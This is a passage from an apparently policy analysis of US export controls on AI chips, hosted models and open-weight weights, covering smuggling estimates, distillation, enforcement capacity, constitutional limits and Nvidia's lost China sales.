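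The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require some developers to report incidents. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's, so a fast report can protect more than one model. But a developer can report only what it knows, and it has an incentive to make a failure sound minor. Researchers at Amazon, not Anthropic, found the bypass that preceded the June order, which is a good reason to accept reports from outsiders too.

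If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the provider can suspend an account, block a type of request or switch the model off. Anthropic switched a model off within hours in June. A chip seller has no comparable power over a chip it has already delivered.

### Why open-weight release ends the developer's monitoring

All of these checks on use depend on requests passing through the developer's servers. Once users run published weights on other hardware, the developer can't check accounts, screen conversations or cut off access. It can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone install it. Taking the file down stops new downloads from that site, but people can still download copies posted elsewhere.

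A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can still check its own customers, and monitoring of chips continues as before. But someone who runs the model privately is hard to find. Eight H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, more than enough to hold DeepSeek-V3. They amount to about 1 per cent of the remote-access threshold and are too few to detect by satellite.

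## Which controls follow the risk more closely

The argument for controlling chips is that fewer chips mean less computing, less computing means weaker or fewer AI systems, and weaker or fewer systems mean less harm. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the first claim fairly well and the second only partly. The third holds for some dangers but not others.

### Fewer chips and less computing

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. In its December 2025 report on the model V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to training it with fewer operations than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could spend heavily on research for the next generation. A company that trails has a motive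 to blame its hardware, but both accounts describe specific effects of the shortage.

Until recently, developers could make up part of the shortage by renting chips abroad. In the week BIS announced its November 2026 rule on rented computing, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The market price to rent a B300, one of the best Blackwell chips, was $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, $150 million buys about 21 million chip-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek used to train V3, and on faster chips. The contract may have set a different price, and Moonshot may find some of the computing elsewhere,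 but this is still a large loss for one developer.

### Less computing and weaker models

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier came from the United States, according to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Moonshot also behaves as if more computing power makes models more capable. It plans to make its next model, Kimi K4, much larger than K3 and wants more Blackwell chips for it, as Chen reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026).

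But Epoch's data also show that training compute and capability scores are only loosely connected. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the Qwen model 4.8 × 10^24, roughly a hundredth as many. Their scores were 147 and 145, with overlapping margins of error. GPT-5 took about sixteen times as many operations to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and scored 150 against 145. Epoch labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion.

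Kimi K3 made the connection between computing and capability look even weaker. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes K3 as approaching the best American systems with comparatively little computing. *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (Axios, 2026) went further, reporting that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead after it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the usual view that China lags by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

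K3 did much worse at building attacks from known software flaws, scoring less than half the top US models' average of 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That would make sense if Moonshot could collect plenty of answers about ordinary programming but few about attacks, which American models usually refuse to help with. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). If the American accusation is right, part of K3's ability came from computing that American developers had already done, which no chip control on China could reach.

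Published measures of the overall AI gap between the US and China disagree widely. Caixin Global (2026) reported a figure from Stanford University's AI Index in April, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at a record low in October. 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) discussed the latest scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in December.

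| Date | Source of the figure | How far the best Chinese models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Stanford AI Index | 2.7 per cent |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 per cent |
| October 2026 | China Daily | About 3 per cent |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 28 per cent (47 points against 65) |

The drop in Chinese models' results between October and December reflects a change in the tests rather than a collapse in the models. In late October, Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more secret questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old tests and twelfth on the new ones. Easy tests make the gaps between good models look small because they all score near the top, so these percentages can show a trend only if the tests stay the same. 祁 thinks the new tests are closer to what matters because they measure whether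 a model can finish long, difficult work.

The American lead may therefore be larger than it looked in the summer. The November rule doesn't explain this, because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro the same month and must have done nearly all the training earlier. 祁 proposes that the cause is American companies now using their own models to speed up their research. That could still depend on chips, since running thousands of AI models as researchers takes a lot of computing.

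The best evidence on the new rule is a forecast. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If the interval doubled to a year, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. That would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier and six months to its worst lag, assuming each new model starts as close to the frontier as before. This delay would matter, but it would not stop Moonshot from competing. It may also be an overestimate, because the rule still lets a Chinese company rent up to 12 million TPP without a licence.

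Its rival Z.AI has already fallen behind. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* similarly describes Chinese developers as facing both pressures. Nobody knows yet how much of the delay is due to chips, and any part caused by the safeguards is evidence for controlling access to models instead. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size.

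### The access effect and the performance effect

GLM-5.4 is an example of a general trend that limits what chip controls can do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the performance a developer can get for its money as:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the amount spent on training, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Together they cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

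The improvement has two effects. Under the *access effect*, a given ability becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Under the *performance effect*, a given budget buys more ability, so the developers with the largest budgets move further ahead. In an illustration by Pilz and colleagues, a large developer reaches a new ability first, a medium-sized developer reaches it later, and an individual reaches it later still. By then the large developer has abilities that neither can match.

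A calculation shows why the difference matters for export controls. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, Epoch's central estimate. If a rival has 1/k of the leader's computing and uses equally good methods, it reaches each ability later by:

delay = 8 months × log₂(k)

A rival with a sixteenth of the leader's computing is 32 months behind. After that time the rival can do what the leader could do at the start, but the leader has gained just as much from better methods and is still 32 months ahead. A control that holds the ratio at sixteen to one can therefore preserve the lead, but it cannot keep a fixed ability out of the rival's reach. To do that, a government would have to halve the rival's computing every eight months, indefinitely.

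The actual delays have been much shorter than this. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Chinese models trailed American ones by only seven months on average. Even if the computing needed halved every five months, the fastest rate in Epoch's range, the formula would give 20 months. The simple version of the model assumes that all developers have equal access to better methods and use only models they train themselves. Chinese developers may have found better methods sooner, and distillation breaks the second assumption.

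Pilz and colleagues also discuss cases in which the leader's advantage stops mattering. Computers have read handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth very little and everyone else has caught up. The same is true of some misuse. Someone attacking a small firm with poor security needs only a model good enough for that task, and gains little from the best one. But a slightly better model can be worth a lot in a zero-sum contest, where only the comparison with the opponent counts. Military competition between states is at least partly zero-sum.

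### Weaker models and less harm

A delay can reduce harm if people use the extra time. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws. The lag in hacking ability was six to ten months through most of 2025, but had shrunk to between four and seven months by July 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so if chip controls slowed their releases by a few months, defenders everywhere would have more time to fix flaws. This is probably the best argument for using chip controls to reduce misuse.

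It doesn't work for every danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology attack may be much easier than defence, and that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Some of the relevant models are also small. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about 10^20 operations. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed could perform that many in about three days. AlphaFold is a valuable scientific tool, but similar models could help people design weapons, and no plausible limit on chips would prevent anyone from training one.

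Chip controls also do nothing about models that are already available. The 2025 spying campaign ran on a model hosted by Anthropic, so the attackers needed an account but hardly any chips of their own, and the number of chips in China has almost no effect on misuse like that.

### Many copies of a permitted model

Capability ceilings have a different, serious weakness. They limit what one model can do, but the harm somebody can cause also depends on how many copies they run. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer's available computing power determines both how capable a model it can train and how many copies it can deploy.

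Suppose two buyers want to attack networks like The Last Ones, the simulated company network in the British tests. One has 1,000 H100s and a model that completes the attack seven times in ten. The other has 100,000 H100s and a model that completes it once in ten, as Kimi K3 did. If both models use as little compute per token as DeepSeek-V3 and each attempt takes 100 million tokens, the first buyer can make about 1,100 attempts a day and complete about 800 of them. The second can make about 110,000 and complete about 11,000. A capability limit set at five completions in ten attempts would restrict the first buyer's model but not the second's, although the second buyer could do over ten times as much damage.

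Prices support the same conclusion. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro and roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Running more copies of a model doesn't help against a target that none of them can break. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage of the exploit-building test, and ten thousand copies might well get stuck at the same point. The objection is therefore strongest where there are many poorly defended targets and weakest where one very hard target matters most.

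Chip supply also matters a great deal for research. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas at once, which Lin said his team could not do. Pilz and colleagues add that if models become good enough to do AI research, the companies with the most computing power could run the most automated researchers. A state with plenty of chips could then import a model just below the export ceiling, run very many copies of it, and use them to build a better model at home, which the ceiling would not cover.

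A regulator could try to fix this by limiting the model's ability multiplied by the number of copies. But to enforce that limit, officials would need to know how many chips the buyer has, so it would partly be a limit on computing power.

Chip controls limit the number of copies better than capability controls do, except when American companies host Chinese models. China Money Network describes early talks between Moonshot and Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and which most companies would struggle to run themselves. If the talks succeeded, American data centres would run copies of a Chinese model that Moonshot lacks the chips to serve on that scale. Those chips would stay under American control, so the deal would not give the Chinese government a large number of copies to use, but it would make K3 easier for everyone else to use, including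 people with bad intentions.

### Four cases

How well a rule follows the risk is easier to judge with particular buyers and models. The table assumes a simple version of each control:

- **Chip ban.** Nobody may export a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China.
- **Compute threshold.** A Chinese customer needs a licence for more than 12 million TPP of computing anywhere, and an exporter needs one for any model trained with 10^26 operations or more.
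- **Capability ceiling.** An exporter needs a licence for any model that completes The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts with its safeguards off. Publishing the weights counts as an export.

| Case | Chip ban | Compute threshold | Capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese hospital group buys 1,000 H100s to read scans | Sale blocked. **Over-restriction** | Licence needed, at 15.8 million TPP. **Over-restriction** unless officials approve it quickly | No effect. About right |
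| A company exports a small distilled model with strong cyber skills | No effect. **Under-restriction** | No effect, because training took few operations. **Under-restriction** | Licence needed. About right |
| A Chinese developer rents 700 H100s in a third country | No effect. **Under-restriction** if the aim is to slow China | No effect, at 11.1 million TPP. **Under-restriction** for the same aim | No effect, because nobody exports a model. **Under-restriction** for the same aim |
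| A developer publishes the weights of a model near the frontier that can hack | No effect on the release. **Under-restriction** | Licence needed only above 10^26 operations. Often **under-restriction** | Licence needed if the developer is in the country that sets the rule. **Under-restriction** if it is abroad |

Whether restricting the hospital's chips is a mistake depends on the government's aim. Its 1,000 chips would be enough to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in under four months. A government that wants to limit China's total computing has to worry that the hospital will rent out the chips at night, while a government worried about cyberattacks has little reason to care. Conditions on use could separate an honest hospital from a front company if officials can check that buyers comply.

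The renter's case is almost the opposite. It could repeat the same run within half a year, but the result would add little to the danger of misuse, since anyone can already download V3. One rental of this size would hardly affect the balance between the United States and China either, but a hundred such rentals would. Neither the chip ban nor the threshold affects these rentals, and a ceiling does not help because the renter develops its own model.

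Of the three controls, only the capability ceiling works for the small distilled model, because officials test the model for the ability they are worried about.

For the open-weight model, whether a capability ceiling works depends on where the developer is. An American ceiling would have stopped or delayed an American release with the hacking ability of Kimi K3, but it doesn't apply to Moonshot in Beijing. Chip controls do have some effect on Moonshot, because they can delay its training. This weakens the case for replacing chip controls with ceilings, since many of the strongest open-weight models come from companies that aren't subject to American model rules.

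### Slowing a rival or stopping a misuse

A government that wants to slow a rival state should care about the ratio between the two countries' total computing. Limits on chips and on installed computing fit that aim because they affect how many models the rival can train, how many copies it can run and how fast its research goes. They also restrict many harmless buyers, but for this aim that is partly intended, since a chip in a hospital can later be used for something else. A ceiling on capability fits the aim badly because it only denies the rival the models it would have imported, and a rival with enough chips can train its own.

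Chip limits cause little delay if they leave the ratio small. The January 2026 policy lets China buy up to half as many H200s as American customers have bought. That cap alone would leave a ratio of two to one, which by the formula above means a delay of eight months, or less if the formula overstates the delay as it did for Kimi K2 Thinking. The real ratio is larger because American companies also buy better chips that China cannot get.

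For a specific misuse, such as criminal attacks on hospitals, the relevant measure is how well the best freely available model performs that task. A capability ceiling addresses this risk much better than a chip limit, because it can restrict a small dangerous model and leave a large harmless one alone. But it is useful only until an equally capable model is available from elsewhere, which for hacking now takes only months.

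## Which controls can be enforced

A rule can closely match a danger and still fail because nobody can enforce it. Enforcement requires officials to detect a violation, find out who committed it, apply their law to that person and, if possible, undo the harm. An audit of a warehouse in Malaysia may show that a server is missing but not who took it, and if the server turns up in Shenzhen, no American court can make anyone there return it.

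### How many chips reached China illegally

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied for years that there was evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The amount smuggled is much less certain.

The most detailed estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of H100s), with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

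Epoch combined two methods. One starts with chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In simplified form:

total smuggled = alleged amount × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the alleged chips reached China, and investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total smuggled is 600,000 chips. If they detect 80 per cent, it is about 190,000, and if they detect 10 per cent, it is 1.5 million. In its full calculation, Epoch judges each case separately and gets a similar range. Its central detection rate of 25 per cent is an informed guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

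The other method starts with sellers inside China, where trading the chips is legal and brokers look for customers fairly openly. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass brokers. This gives a central estimate of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The assumed sales per broker range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, so the closeness of the two estimates is only limited evidence that they are right.

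The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk have also published estimates. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts for the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
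|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Published November 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | None given |

An H100 uses about one kilowatt, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.5 million of them, and newer chips do more work per watt. The SemiAnalysis figure is therefore near or above the top of Epoch's range, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026. It comes from a supply-chain model that the firm sells to subscribers, and the article does not show the calculation. The other three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed several assumptions from CNAS.

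Customs records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Nanos and colleagues support the SemiAnalysis figure with a larger mismatch: China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Much of that gap could be innocent, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. Their evidence on prices is better, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

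Traces of chips in finished models are weaker evidence. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. But at the time, Chinese developers could generally rent such chips abroad legally, so the signs do not prove smuggling.

### Megaspeed and the problem of proof

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, is the best-known suspected case. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them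 said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating.

A year after the audit, outsiders still can't tell whether 50,000 chips left Malaysia. The answer would noticeably change the national estimates, because Megaspeed accounts for about two-fifths of the computing in Epoch's list of alleged cases. The case against employees of the American server maker Super Micro accounts for another half.

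The Super Micro case is stronger because prosecutors have brought charges, accusing a co-founder of the company and others of smuggling AI servers to China. OBON, a Bangkok firm, reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Anyone who had compared these figures before delivery could have seen the problem. The indictment describes $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch AI interprets other passages to mean that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers did.

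Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Ownership can be harder to trace once chips are in China. Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

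A simple check for buyers such as these is to ask whether a company has any business use for so many chips. This check would miss buyers with an obvious use for them, such as universities. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the non-profit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records to trace restricted chips to universities.

### Agents, budgets and fines

American law applies to the exporter, and the United States also claims authority over resellers abroad through the foreign direct product rule, but investigators need help from the country where the reseller operates. Under American pressure, Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for US AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).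 The shipment's value equals about 0.4 per cent of the two-year gap in the customs figures.

BIS has few people for this work. Kessler (2026), who heads the agency, described its enforcement resources as "spread too thin" in testimony to Congress, *FY27 BIS Budget*. For the 2026 fiscal year, the enforcement unit had 299 positions and a budget of $122 million, which was less than a twentieth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. It had 25 officials abroad to cover every kind of controlled export, including chips. Kessler asked for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials abroad.

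Congress appears to accept much of BIS's case for more money. According to Torres (2026), BIS as a whole received $235 million for 2026 and asked for $450 million for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. More money won't automatically make the agency better run. GAO found that BIS gained 182 funded positions between 2013 and 2024 without a long-term plan for the staff it needed.

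BIS's fines have risen faster than its staff, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes, however, that government training for exporters has slowed. Large fines work best on companies with a business to protect, such as the chip-design firm Cadence, which paid $95 million.

Fines are less of a deterrent to a smuggler. Suppose a front company buys a server for $100 and sells it in China for $150 to $200, the mark-up that Epoch AI considers possible. If officials catch a quarter of such deals and collect twice the purchase price each time, the expected fine is $50. That would cancel all of the profit at the low end and half of it at the high end. But this assumes that officials collect from everyone they catch, and a front company can close before it pays. The threat of prison is a further deterrent, but only for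 people whom the United States can arrest.

### Accounts, nationality and copied answers

A hosted model is much easier to supervise than a chip in a foreign warehouse, but it is hard to find out who is behind an account.

An internet address shows a user's location at best, and the user can disguise it. A passport shows nationality, but US permanent residents are also exempt, so the provider would need immigration papers too. If an American company builds a legal-research tool on a model, the model's provider may never learn the names of the tool's users. A nationality rule therefore also depends on all such companies to check their users.

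Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is harder to stop because each request can look harmless. In February 2026, Anthropic complained of distillation and attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Collecting the answers costs little. If each of the 16 million answers ran to 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, all of them would cost about $480,000, plus the expense of disguising the accounts. The data-centre deal that Moonshot dropped in November was worth $150 million, more than 300 times the cost of the tokens.

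Closing the accounts stops further copying but doesn't recover the answers already collected. It is also hard to prove from a finished model that its developer copied another one, because public web pages contain plenty of AI-written text. A provider's records are better evidence, but they link requests only to accounts and payment details, so the provider still has to show who controlled those.

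The remedies for distillation are mostly private. Distillation breaks the provider's terms of use, so the provider can ban the customer or sue, though a judgment against a company with no American assets may be worth little. Whether distillation also breaks export law depends on the unresolved dispute over hosted access. Providers can make copying less useful by hiding the model's detailed reasoning or limiting how much one customer can ask, though this also inconveniences honest customers. Such measures may already have slowed Z.AI.

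### Published weights and foreign developers

Officials can easily see when a model's weights are published and usually know who made it, but they can't reverse the release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint is before publication for an American model and the supply of chips for a Chinese one.

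The United States has some leverage over foreign developers, but not much over what they publish. In January 2025, BIS put Zhipu, now called Z.AI, on the Entity List, which restricted its purchases of American technology. The company still later released GLM-5.2, which was for a time the best open-weight model at hacking. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also claimed authority over some weights that foreign companies trained on controlled chips. But the rule exempted published weights, so it would not have applied to GLM-5.2 even if BIS had enforced it.

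The US government could forbid American cloud companies to host a foreign model, which would keep it away from some users who lack the hardware to run it. An attacker with a server could still download a copy from another source. Banning Americans from downloading the model would raise a constitutional question, because the Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans have a right to receive political publications from abroad.

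The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is a larger obstacle to licensing American weights. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The nearest precedents are court challenges to the encryption controls of the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), appeals judges found that encryption source code could be protected speech and that the export licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

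Weights are a harder case than source code. People write source code and read it to learn how a program works, but training produces weights, and nobody can read them the same way. The government could argue that it is restricting what the file does, as it would with a machine. A publisher could reply that researchers study and modify weights, and that publishing them is how a laboratory shares its findings.

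If weights are speech, a licensing system would need unusual safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself and prove its case there. Under export licensing, by contrast, agencies can take 90 days to settle a dispute, an exporter normally has to apply and wait, and the law exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review. The safest rule for weights would make the developer prove that a model is below the ceiling, so it could be the hardest to defend in court.

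Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for a court to settle the question. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) sees only a narrow path for federal regulation after a series of Supreme Court rulings. A capability ceiling would probably have a better chance in court than a compute threshold, because it restricts fewer harmless models. Foreign releases would weaken the government's case over time, since a judge may reasonably ask what a licence achieves if anyone can download an equally dangerous Chinese model.

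### Gradual leaks and sudden ones

| What the rule restricts | Can officials see a breach? | Can they find who did it? | Does US law reach them? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sent abroad | Often, but months late | Sometimes no further than a front company | The exporter, but not in practice a buyer in China | Rarely, once the chips are in China |
| Chips rented abroad | Yes, if the operator cooperates | Only if the customer's ownership is clear | Indirectly, because the operator needs US chips | Future use only |
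| A hosted American model | The provider can see unusual use | Often not | The provider, but not every user | Future use only |
| Published American weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, within constitutional limits | No |
| Published foreign weights | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all | No |

A chip control loses effect in proportion to the number of chips smuggled past it. On Epoch's central estimate, halving the smuggling through 2025 would have cut China's AI computing by about a sixth. Smuggled chips also leave evidence in customs entries, serial numbers and power bills, and they can't be copied. Even an imperfect control raises the price of the chips that get through. One alleged dealer sold about $50 million of chips for roughly $103 million.

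A laboratory loses control of a model if a single copy of the weights leaks, even after a year of perfect protection, because the new holder can make as many copies as it likes. Until a copy leaks, a control on a hosted model can work almost completely, as it did when Anthropic switched off two models in June.

Smuggling undermines some aims of chip controls more than others. Even if a third of China's computing is smuggled, the controls can still slow a national effort that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but they are nearly useless against a criminal group that needs eight.

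### Whether layers of control help

Officials often hope that several controls will work better together than any one alone. For example, if three checks each stop half of all smuggling attempts and fail for unrelated reasons, one attempt in eight gets past all three.

But checks often fail for the same reason. A front company with convincing papers can satisfy the server maker, Nvidia and a licensing officer, because all three may be reading the same papers. If those papers fool all three, half of the attempts still succeed. One order of 2,400 chips in Epoch's list, worth about $120 million, was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch still counts the chips as smuggled. A signed location reply or a power reading would be a better second check because it doesn't depend on the buyer's documents.

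Adding checks to one route also leaves the others open. For years the United States restricted chip shipments to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in Malaysia. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing.

Smuggling appears to have offset part of the computing power China lost when the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over about three months after the ban. Epoch AI converts that to roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents, about as much processing power as China had been getting from H20s in an average quarter. The offset was smaller than this comparison suggests, because some of the smuggling would have happened anyway and the H20's fast memory made it more useful than its processing power indicates.

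The rule of November 2026 is a better test of layering, because it restricts rentals and shipments to Southeast Asia at the same time. Early results favour layering. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), The Information's Asia bureau chief discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot now have money for more computing than they can get.

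Smugglers have also started to adapt. Within about three weeks of the rule, Morales (2026) reported in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* that they were looking for new routes through Europe. The first few weeks therefore probably overstate the rule's lasting effect. But the move doesn't mean that the rule has failed, because a longer route costs more and European customs services may be more willing to cooperate.

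Patel and colleagues make the more basic objection that restricting rentals removes a useful form of supervision. The United States can watch what a Chinese laboratory does with chips in Malaysia and cut off its access almost instantly, but can do neither once the chips are in China. This argument would be strong if most lost rentals turned into smuggled chips. But replacing a large rented cluster with smuggled chips would be difficult, since the buyer would have to obtain thousands of matching servers, pay the mark-up and do without the manufacturer's normal support. American officials also had the power to watch rented chips before November and apparently made little use of it.

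Controls on chips and models can also support each other. Distillation lets a developer with few chips use the results of someone else's training, so blocking it makes a chip shortage harder to escape. Chip limits slow foreign developers whose published weights American licences cannot stop. But each new control needs enforcement. The November rule requires BIS to learn who rents computing across several countries, and BIS has 25 enforcement officials abroad until Congress provides more money.

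## Effects on trade and market access

Chip sellers, cloud firms, model developers and buyers in third countries have fared very differently under export controls. When officials can enforce a control, someone loses business, but often not the company whose product is restricted. Nvidia has lost its data-centre sales in China but still doubled its revenue in the past year. Banks in Malaysia have suspended loans for data centres that may never have had a Chinese customer.

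### Nvidia's lost sales in China

Nvidia's annual reports list sales to customers billed in China and Hong Kong. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar 2024.

| Fiscal year | Sales to China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26 per cent |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21 per cent |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17 per cent |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13 per cent |

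These figures include gaming chips and leave out chips that a Chinese company bought through Singapore, so they are only a rough guide to AI chip sales. Still, China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved while the dollar value of its sales there more than doubled. The chip limits of 2022 and 2023 did not shrink Nvidia's Chinese business, because each time the company soon had a permitted chip to sell.

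The April 2025 letter on the H20 stopped Nvidia from delivering chips it had already made or ordered. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended that month, equal to a tenth of the quarter's revenue, and reversed only $180 million of it the following quarter (Nvidia, 2026). AMD took a charge of about $800 million on its MI308.

After the US government allowed H20 sales to China again in August 2025, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips that quarter if the two governments settled their differences (Fortune, 2025). They did not, and its finance chief called H20 sales for the quarter "insignificant", according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases, so an American licence no longer guaranteed a sale.

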